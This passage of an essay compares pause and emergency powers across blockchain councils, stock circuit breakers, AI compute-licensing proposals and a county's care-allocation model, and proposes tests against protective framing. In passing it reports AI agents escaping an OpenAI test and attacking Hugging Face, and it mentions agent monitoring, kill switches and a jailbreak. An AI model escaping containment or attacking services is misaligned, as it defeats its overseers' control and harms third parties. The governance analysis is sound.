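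| Project | Who can start a halt | Who can end it | Time limit | Changing the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | The pause deputy alone, or the security council | The security council, by 75 percent | Three months, or six if a second pause follows; the council can reset it | Security council and Foundation together |
| Compound | The pause guardian, or a token vote | The same | None | A token vote and a seven-day wait |
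| Arbitrum | Nine of twelve council members | Depends on the action; a governance decision for the funds frozen in April 2026 | None | Nine of twelve members and a delay, or a token vote |
| Sky, until 2025 | Holders who gave up enough tokens | Nobody, since the shutdown was permanent | None | A token vote and a 48-hour wait |

Sky may make its remaining emergency controls easier to use. Its *Atlas Edit Weekly Cycle Proposal* (July 2026) would exempt groups from the usual minimum number of signers if they can only freeze or pause something.

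### Freezing stolen money on Sui and Arbitrum

On 22 May 2025, a thief used an arithmetic bug to take about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. About $60 million left the network. Sui's validators, who run the computers that approve its transactions, froze the other $160 million by adding the thief's addresses to a list of transactions to reject. They coordinated with the Sui Foundation and acted without a vote, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*.

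Sui's validators had the technical ability to pause transactions, though no document had named them as having that right. A transaction needs approval from validators with about two thirds of the stake, the money deposited in support of them, so it fails if validators with a little over a third refuse.

Critics said the freeze revealed central control. They argued that validators who would reject a thief's transactions at the Foundation's suggestion might reject anyone's, and that a government could order them to. Blockworks noted that each validator had to post a bond worth about $114 million, which made the Foundation's suggestions hard to refuse. The Foundation replied that neither it nor Mysten Labs, the company that developed Sui, could block addresses or control validators. Both sides could be right, since validators may follow the Foundation's suggestions even if it cannot force them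 to. A request that many validators had reasons to refuse would be a better test of their independence, because almost everyone wanted this money returned.

Taking the money from the thief required more agreement than freezing it. Mysten Labs first proposed code that would let a recovery transaction skip the signature check, but withdrew it within hours after protests. The validators then voted on an upgrade that permitted exactly two such transactions, and those with 90.9 percent of the stake approved it, according to the Sui Foundation's *Cetus incident response onchain community vote*. The money was to go to a multisig wallet that needed four of six keys, with two keys each for Cetus, the Foundation and an auditing firm. Any two of the three could therefore move the money, and none could take it or block its return alone. The Foundation left its own stake out of the count to stay neutral,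 but it also ran the vote, held two of the keys and had agreed to lend Cetus money.

Arbitrum had a formal body, its Security Council, to respond to a similar theft from the project KelpDAO in April 2026. The council froze 30,766 ether held by the thief, worth about $71 million. Its *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council briefly changed a contract so that it could act in the thief's name, moved the coins to a locked address, and changed the contract back. Only a further governance decision could release the coins.

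Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum were grateful. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council could use the same method to act in anyone's name. Others asked who may request a freeze and on what grounds. Arbitrum's constitution limits emergency actions to "a true security emergency" and gives a critical vulnerability in the chain as an example. Whether the theft qualified is debatable because, according to Greenfield, the fault was in a bridge between networks.

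On 1 May, lawyers for people with unrelated, unpaid court judgments against North Korea and Iran claimed the frozen coins, arguing that they were North Korean property because North Korean hackers had stolen them. A judge let the vote on releasing the coins go ahead but did not decide who owned them, according to The Defiant's *Court greenlights Arbitrum DAO vote to move $71M in recovered Kelp ETH*. Anyone designing a pause that can freeze money should decide beforehand who will hear rival claims to the money.

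### Circuit breakers

American stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall far enough. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading stops for fifteen minutes. A fall of 13 percent causes another fifteen-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. In March 2020 the 7 percent rule stopped trading on four days. Because the rules set the trigger and length of each halt in advance, officials did not have to judge whether investors were panicking, and banks could not lobby to prolong a halt that suited them.

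The people who write an automatic pause rule can still design it badly. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for fifteen minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening. Many observers blamed investors who rushed to sell before the market closed, and the authorities abandoned the rule that evening.

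The county could set a trigger of this kind by having the program suspend the model whenever it recommends more than 50 cuts in a month, compared with an average of about 33. That would catch a faulty new version that suddenly cut far more people's care, but not this year's 400 cuts, which came at the usual rate. An agency that wanted the savings could also keep each month's total just below 50.

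Axios reports that OpenAI's monitoring system alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must pause the activity if they can't.

### Chips that need permission to run

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a shared power to pause most of the world's AI computing, for use if legal liability proves too weak to control dangerous AI. Large AI chips, though not those in consumer devices, would contain a secure component that lets them run only if they receive signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. If the bodies stopped signing, the world could lose 90 to 99 percent of its AI computing power for a year or two, giving people time to prepare for a danger.

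The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not keep one country's chips running while stopping another's. This is the best feature of the plan, because it removes the temptation to use the pause against a rival. But a halt aimed at one laboratory's experiment would also stop the models that hospitals and the county use.

If the chips need all three signatures to run, any one body can stop them by refusing to sign. A single government that controlled one of the bodies could demand concessions from the whole world each week. The chips would also stop by accident about once every fifteen months if each body failed to sign on time in one week out of 200. With a two-of-three rule, accidental stops would happen only about once in 250 years, but a deliberate pause would require two bodies to refuse.

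Other proposals would apply only to the largest computations, so they would not stop the county's model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) brings together ideas for preventing anyone from training a dangerously powerful model. Chips could be designed to stop after a set amount of computation, or to need a new licence to continue. A registry would track who owns them, and authorised parties would have to approve the operation of very large clusters. Regulators in two rival countries could each hold one of the keys needed for that approval.

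Approval would have to come before the computation starts. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention possible limits of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster running at full speed under these limits could complete the largest allowed run in about 28 hours. Under a weekly signature scheme like Buterin's, it could finish before the next signature was due. A licence for a fixed number of operations would be much safer. The limits would also need regular updates because better training methods produce equally capable models with less computation.

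None of these schemes would stop chips sold without the mechanism. Axios describes a proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips with the mechanism. According to the proposal, licensing technology already exists but would need hardening against skilled attackers, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate.

### Rules for ending a pause

Automatic expiry works best when nobody can stop a freeze from ending. On the ZKsync network, the security council can end a freeze at any time, and anyone can end it once the permitted period has passed (OpenZeppelin, 2024), so the council cannot keep the network frozen by doing nothing. However, the same rules removed the waiting period between freezes, which makes repeated freezes easier.

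Letting the power to pause expire, rather than each individual pause, can be dangerous. In November 2025, thieves took more than $120 million from the exchange Balancer. Its designers had allowed each pool of money to be paused only during a limited period after its creation, and Balancer said that many of the affected pools were "outside the pause window", according to FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after $120 million Balancer hack* (2025). ForkLog reported that an automatic response system suspended newer pools before they lost much. The older pools were just as easy to steal from, so Balancer had no good reason to let their protection lapse.

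A renewable term avoids this danger only if the renewal does not fail by accident or because one powerful party wants it to. ENS, which gives blockchain addresses readable names, has a council of eight that can cancel malicious proposals after they pass a vote. Its authority was due to end on 24 July 2026. Token holders rejected a renewal by 3.86 million votes to 1.14 million, according to ENS DAO's *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026). The project's founder cast the deciding votes, and one delegate said the organisation "looks like it has been captured" (The Defiant's *ENS community member proposes dissolving DAO after founder blocks Security Council renewal*). By 20 July, token holders had approved a successor (ENS, 2026). The new council needs five votes instead of four and has a procedure for removing members who exceed their mandate, so it may be better. For a few weeks,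 though, the largest voter could decide whether the council would continue.

Renewals can also become too easy. Compound's guardian may pause functions and cancel malicious proposals. Token holders used to extend the cancelling power one year at a time, but in February 2026 they approved Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026), which moved that power's expiry date from September 2026 to February 2030.

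In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers progressively harder to renew. A president could declare an emergency alone, but only for the week or two that lawmakers need to meet. A simple majority could then extend it for two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the following two 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. South Africa's constitution is less strict, requiring a majority for the first extension and 60 percent for later ones.

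Rising majorities make it harder for a government to extend an emergency with only its own supporters' votes, but they could also let a minority end an emergency that is still real. In the last stage of Ackerman's proposal, just over a fifth of lawmakers could do so, though by then the legislature would have had more than six months to pass an ordinary law dealing with the danger. The majority that the county's panel needs to extend a suspension should not rise to unanimity, because that would end most justified suspensions.

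The other release rules depend on written reasons, because a reviewer needs them to check whether the agency has fixed what went wrong. Arbitrum's council explains its actions only after the emergency, which is sensible when an earlier explanation would help a thief. A county that suspends a model for leaving out night-time care has no such reason to wait.

### A model rule for the county

The county could combine these safeguards in one rule:

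1. A resident facing a cut, or her caseworker, may pause that cut for fourteen days. An independent hearing officer may extend the pause until a nurse has reassessed her.
2. Any two of the five panel members may suspend the model for fourteen days. The program does the same automatically if the model recommends more than 50 cuts in a month.
3. During a suspension, no cut based on the model begins and the program holds its unsent letters. Nurses decide new and urgent cases, and the hearing officer may restore hours already cut.
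4. Within two working days, the panel publishes the reasons and a condition for resuming that an outsider could check.
5. A suspension then expires unless three of the five members extend it for sixty days. Each later extension of sixty days needs four.
6. The hearing officer ends a suspension early if the agency has met the condition. The director cannot end one.
7. Nobody may start a second suspension on the same grounds without new evidence.
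8. No more than one panel member may work for the county.
9. Only the county board may withdraw the model permanently or change this rule, after thirty days' public notice. A change does not affect a suspension already in force.

One person can put a single cut on hold, but starting a suspension of the whole model takes two because it affects everyone the agency serves. The third clause limits the work a suspension creates. About 120 residents come up for assessment in a fortnight, and most can wait because they keep their present hours until then, so the nurses need to deal only with people who have no care yet or need more.

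The eighth clause follows from the fifth. Once an extension needs four votes, any two members can end the suspension, so the county could end it with two employees on the panel. To prevent this, the county would have to replace at least two of the nurse, the caseworker and the lawyer with people from outside.

The board could still abolish the panel, much as Sky's token holders disabled a shutdown mechanism that a minority could have used against them. An elected board should be able to change its own rules. But it would have to give residents a month's notice, and abolishing the panel would not lift a suspension already in force.

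## How claims of protection are used to take decisions away from people

In an emergency, an official may say that she has no time to give a month's notice. Suppose someone forges an instruction from the panel's hospital doctor to suspend the county's model, and a clerk spots the forgery just in time. The director tells the board that criminals could disrupt care for 3,000 disabled people, and asks it to move the panel's power to her office that evening. She may be right about the danger, but she would also gain control of the only body that can delay the savings she wants to make.

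Her request is an example of protective framing, which means presenting the removal of someone's choice as a way of keeping them or others safe. It typically goes through five steps:

1. Someone names a threat. Here it is the forged instruction, which is real.
2. The speaker presents one actor as the only competent protector. The director has security staff and the panel has none.
3. The speaker calls the ordinary checks too slow, in this case the thirty days' notice.
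4. The choice moves to the protector. The board gives the director the power to suspend the model.
5. Nobody sets a condition for giving it back.

The first four steps can all be reasonable. The board would be taking a sensible precaution if it moved the power for thirty days, or until the panel had a secure way to sign its instructions. Without a limit like this, the director still holds the power long after people have forgotten the forgery.

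### Securitization

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described much of this process in *Security* (1998) and called it securitization. An actor declares that something with a claim to survival, the "referent object", faces an existential threat. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that if the relevant audience accepts this, the actor can take emergency measures that normal politics would not allow. In the county, the director is the actor, the residents' care is the referent object and the board is the audience. Until the board accepts her claim, she has made only a "securitizing move".

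The theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some statements change a situation as well as describe it. Saying "I do" at a wedding makes someone married, and calling a problem a security threat changes what people will let officials do about it. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism, yet governments cited terrorism when they suspended civil rights and expanded surveillance.

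Securitization theory is useful for drawing attention to the audience, which can refuse or attach conditions, but less useful for judging whether a threat is real. Some critics think that certain dangers, such as climate change, deserve emergency treatment. Lene Hansen, who works in the same tradition, objected that a theory about powerful people's words can overlook endangered people who cannot make themselves heard. For example, no board will hold an evening meeting about the woman who stands to lose 14 hours of care, though she may fall or develop bedsores.

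Governments may also use the word "safety" for very different aims. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words tend to appear near "safety" in official AI documents from 2023 to 2025. The strongest association was with "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China, where the word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Officials may act differently from what these documents suggest. But a power to keep a model robust would permit much less than a power to keep society stable, so anyone asked to grant a "safety" power should find out what it is meant to protect.

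### Protecting people from their own choices

The director says she is protecting residents from a criminal. In other cases, people claim to be protecting someone from himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines paternalism as interfering with a person against their will, on the ground that this will make them better off or protect them from harm. Suppose the model recommends reducing a man's care from 30 hours a week to 22. He is pleased because he is tired of having strangers in his house, but his caseworker thinks he will fall.

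Soft paternalism allows her to interfere only to find out whether his choice is voluntary and informed. John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in time, a bystander may hold him back, but once he knows about the damage he may cross. Similarly, the caseworker could pause the change for fourteen days, tell him what the nurse saw, and then respect his answer. Hard paternalism would let her keep him at 30 hours even after he understood the risk.

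The rule for ending a pause shows whether the paternalism is soft or hard. Someone who pauses a decision only to check that the person understands it must let them proceed once they do, which is soft paternalism. A vendor's filter that blocks all questions about a medicine, for the users' own good, is hard paternalism because it keeps blocking even users who are informed. A warning that users could read and dismiss would be soft.

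The encyclopedia also distinguishes mistakes about facts from disagreements about values. If the man wrongly believes that he has to pay for evening visits, the caseworker can correct him, but preferring privacy to safety is not a factual mistake.

Many protective claims concern harm to other people, so they are not paternalistic. The June order against Anthropic's models was supposed to protect the public from foreign military intelligence, so whether the models' users accepted the risk would not have mattered. The important questions are then how serious the danger to others is and whether the restriction reduces it.

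### What happens under states of emergency

Governments claimed emergency powers long before anyone paused AI systems, so researchers have been able to study what tends to follow. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) examined sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They matched declared emergencies with democracy ratings that draw on more than 3,000 country experts and include 54 cases of substantial decline. They also accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality, according to their Good Authority article on an earlier version of the study, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019).

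The 75 percent figure is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, an emergency would raise that chance to 3.5 percent, and most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

It is also hard to tell how much of the increase the emergencies caused. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a step toward doing so, and an attempted coup can damage a democracy whether or not the government takes special powers. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this problem in the earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), where they called emergencies a potential symptom of a seriously ill democracy as well as something that may speed its decay. That version put the increase at 59 percent. The difference between the two estimates suggests that the result depends on how the researchers set up the analysis,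 so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

The causal evidence about war is stronger. *War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) compares countries that entered each of 135 conflicts since 1948 with countries that remained at peace over the same years. Democracy scores fell by about 3 percent when a conflict began and were 13 percent lower after ten years, although the median conflict lasted only three years. Scores had been rising slightly before the conflicts, so an earlier decline does not explain the fall.

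The damage was limited to certain settings, including first-time conflicts, civil wars and wars the government won. Governments that weakened democracy during a war were no more likely to win it. This is good evidence against leaders' claims that they must escape ordinary checks to protect the country, though it doesn't show that every emergency power is useless. War also harms institutions in ways that have little to do with what leaders say about it.

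Other findings are more reassuring. The V-Dem Institute's *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* (2020) reports that four months into the Covid-19 pandemic, most democracies had responded with no violations of democratic standards or only minor ones. The law-review essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism is most likely to harm democracy by speeding the growth of the state and corrupting democratic politics, and less likely to do so through emergency powers.

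The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five countries shows how governments abuse claims of protection, but not how often, because democracy had already declined in all five. Hungary has been under successive states of emergency since 2015, first over migration, then Covid-19, then the war in Ukraine. A rule against declaring a second emergency on the same grounds would not have prevented this, because the grounds changed each time. The seventh clause of the county's model rule has the same gap. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 but had to abandon it after one night, after large crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted and some of the security forces hesitated. In securitization theory, his declaration was a securitizing move that its audience rejected.

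### Vendors and safety

AI companies describe themselves as protectors in much of what they publish. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users and governments, but rarely made clear who would answer for actual harm. Google wrote that companies and developers are "at the frontline of defense from bad actors". OpenAI wrote that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, but this gives no particular person a way to enforce that duty.

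The companies also tried to influence their own regulation. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google urged governments to be cautious about changing who is liable for harm. De and colleagues conclude that the companies present themselves as responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

That conclusion is plausible, but their method can't establish it, because they interpreted texts written for the public, which show how a company wants to appear but little about how it behaves. Their approach also makes it hard to judge any company favorably, since inviting regulators in can look like a bid for legitimacy and resisting them looks like avoiding control. Asking for narrowly targeted rules is reasonable. A fairer criticism is that vendors don't meet that standard themselves, because their contracts often let them immediately suspend a customer's whole account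 on their own judgment.

The most prominent recent dispute of this kind concerns a law that Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) for the companies that build the most advanced models. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

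The wait is meant for a world in which AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic said Claude already wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). If each model helps produce the next one sooner, people have less time to find out what each one can do.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies turning regulation to their own advantage. If the assessments and tests cost $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25 percent of that revenue on them, while one with $500 million would spend 10 percent. An established company could welcome this cost because it would hurt smaller rivals much more.

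The effect of the wait depends on how Congress writes it. The leader would keep its lead if every company had to wait the same number of days, but its rivals would catch up if the wait applied only to a company with a model stronger than all others. Anyone can check which rule a bill uses without knowing what Amodei hopes to gain. His plan would also give the government and outside evaluators power over Anthropic, so the risk of capture is a poor reason to reject the idea outright, though it does justify examining the details.

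### Governments and national security

A government usually has a better claim to act as protector than a vendor does, because voters can remove it and it may have secret evidence of a threat. But when the evidence is secret, the public has to trust that the threat is real.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this kind of objection to the June order. The Commerce Department had published no criteria for using export controls in this way, and the institute warned that later administrations could use the same tool against any company they found inconvenient. An executive order earlier that month had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing for advanced models, but the letter to Anthropic imposed a licensing requirement, with less process than the voluntary scheme.

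The institute is right that when a power has no published criteria, other companies cannot know how to avoid having it used against them. Its criticism is unsurprising, though, because it opposes most regulation of this sort.

### Movements and catastrophe

People who campaign for limits on AI can't pause it themselves, so they ask governments to take that power. Some argue that if AI could kill all eight billion people, even a one-in-a-million chance of this would amount to 8,000 expected deaths, which would outweigh most ordinary drawbacks.

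If a tiny chance of enormous harm is enough to justify a restriction, it can justify almost any restriction on almost anyone for as long as that chance remains. Nobody can check whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion. Many campaigners think it is far higher, and they are more persuasive when they point to evidence that others can examine, such as the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test and attacked Hugging Face.

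*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) argues that phrases like "catastrophic risk" and "cold war" can serve commercial and political interests and shut down debate about what safety should mean. It cites Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, who spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?" If a law allowed pauses only for disasters, nobody would use it to pause a cut to one person's care. However, harms to individuals do not make disasters less likely, and a legislature can deal with both.

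A more radical argument is that research on controlling AI is part of the danger. Dictators have always depended on people who might lie, disobey or change sides. Even the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, depended on informants who could be unreliable. AI systems that did exactly as they were told would free a ruler from this dependence, so research that makes AI easier to control also makes it more useful to whoever controls it.

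The argument about obedience is serious, but it doesn't apply equally to all safety research. A study that demonstrates a danger gives nobody much extra control. And if people cannot control a powerful AI system, the system itself may end up with the power, which is not much better. The argument applies most directly to kill switches, because a government that can stop a rogue agent can also stop the model that an opposition newspaper uses.

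### The quarrel over ceding decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about making AI itself the protector. Mills reported on the 25th in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that they disagreed over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) recounts that some people inside Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

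Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimate government or self-determination. He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills' *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

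These executives all sell AI that helps make decisions, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only a week earlier. Each had a commercial reason to sound like the defender of human control.

According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it carry out tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more freedom for AI could save many lives. The distinction is clear for a cancer drug but much less so for the county. Recommending one person's care hours is a task. But if caseworkers approve nearly all of the recommendations, the model largely decides how the county divides its care budget, even though no one voted to let it govern. It seems more useful to ask whether people could take the decision back. A county that has dismissed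 its nurses could not do so quickly.

### When the danger is real

A person who gains from a warning may still be right. In the 1980s, the American company DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support international limits on these chemicals. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some European producers suspected the Americans of using an environmental scare to win sales for substitutes. DuPont did stand to gain, but the warning was true because CFCs were destroying the ozone layer.

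How much to discount a self-interested warning depends on how often its source raises false alarms. Suppose a suspected danger has a 10 percent chance of being real. A disinterested expert always warns when the danger is real, and warns 5 percent of the time when it is not. Her warning raises the chance to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69 percent. A vendor that profits from alarm also always warns when the danger is real, but warns half the time when it is not. Its warning raises the chance to only about 18 percent. If the vendor would warn no matter what, its warning is not evidence for or against the danger, and the chance stays at 10 percent.

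An accusation of bad faith can also serve the accuser's interests. A company that dislikes a testing rule can call it capture, and a director who dislikes a suspension can say that the panel only wants a bigger care budget. Both accusations are easy to make and draw attention away from the model. Sacks objected to Amodei's plan but had defended the June order, so he did not oppose government power over AI in principle. Someone who fears capture could ask Congress to exempt small companies and to have outsiders choose the evaluators. Those changes would address much of the objection and still leave a way to stop a dangerous model.

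Motives are also hard to prove. Judge Lin took six months to conclude that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and the D.C. Circuit then judged the same officials' motives differently. A safeguard that requires proof of bad faith would come too late for most pauses.

### Tests that do not depend on motive

The international-relations scholar Rita Floyd has proposed conditions for justified emergency measures, based on the just war tradition. According to *Symposium introduction*, there must be a real existential threat to something worth protecting, and the actor must sincerely intend to protect it. The measures must be expected to do more good than harm and have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives. They must also end once the threat has gone.

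The criminologist Ian Loader replied that officials often deny they are using emergency measures, and that they act in moments of anxiety, when a list of principles may have little influence. Sincerity is an especially difficult condition to check. Floyd does not require legitimate authority, because groups other than states can securitize an issue. A right to pause AI-assisted decisions must require it, since whoever holds that right has power over everyone else.

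Five tests avoid the question of sincerity, and each blocks a step in protective framing:

- **Evidence open to challenge.** Someone independent of the speaker can examine the evidence for the threat and dispute it. If the evidence is secret, a judge with a security clearance can do this.
- **The same rule for rivals.** The speaker accepts the same restriction on its competitors, its allies and itself when they pose the same danger. This makes it harder to use a threat to single out an opponent or to present oneself as the only safe pair of hands.
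- **The narrowest scope.** The measure stops only what the evidence shows to be dangerous. A narrow measure can start quickly, because a mistake does less damage.
- **An appeal for those protected.** People who lose a choice for their own good, or for someone else's, can contest the decision before a person who did not make it.
- **An end date.** The power returns automatically unless its holder justifies keeping it. The V-Dem Institute counts an expansion of executive power without a sunset clause and oversight as a violation of democratic standards in an emergency.

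The following table applies them to Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude and to the government's order of June 2026.

| Test | Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence open to challenge | Partly: the Pentagon could test Claude's reliability, but the surveillance limit rests on a view of what the law should cover | No: the letter gave no technical details |
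| Same rule for rivals | Largely: the limits cost Anthropic business and gave it no power over other vendors | No: other models found the same weaknesses and stayed available |
| Narrowest scope | Yes: Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two | No: it covered every foreigner, and a second model that only chosen partners could use |
| Appeal for those protected | No: the Pentagon could negotiate or leave, but soldiers and people under surveillance had no say | No: customers had almost no route to challenge it |
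| End date | No: "not yet reliable" implies a condition, but Anthropic is not known to have set a standard for meeting it | No: it applied "until further notice" |

The order fails all five tests. The jailbreak may still have been harmful, but because the order failed these tests, outsiders had no good way to find out. Meeting the tests would have caused little delay. Lutnick could have ordered Anthropic to block the technique in Fable 5 immediately, with the order lapsing after fourteen days unless he renewed it with reasons. In those two weeks, a judge could have examined the secret evidence, customers could have asked for exceptions, and the department could have sent the same letter to any other company whose model did the same thing.

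Anthropic could have improved its weapons limit by publishing a reliability standard and letting an independent evaluator decide when Claude had met it. A reliability test could not settle the disagreement over the surveillance limit, which is about what the government should be allowed to do to its citizens and is a matter for legislation.

These tests can't always prevent abuse. A government can respect an end date and then find new grounds for emergency powers, as Hungary's did, and an appeal is of little use if the person hearing it works for the director. The tests also can't measure the danger. Someone facing an attack in progress should act first and meet the tests over the following days.

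In the county, the board could apply the tests to the director's request that same evening. The forged instruction justifies a new way of verifying the panel's messages, perhaps with a phone call to the doctor, but not taking away the panel's power to suspend the model. The board could also ask the director whether she should lose that power if the next forgery is in her name, since the same reasoning would apply to her.
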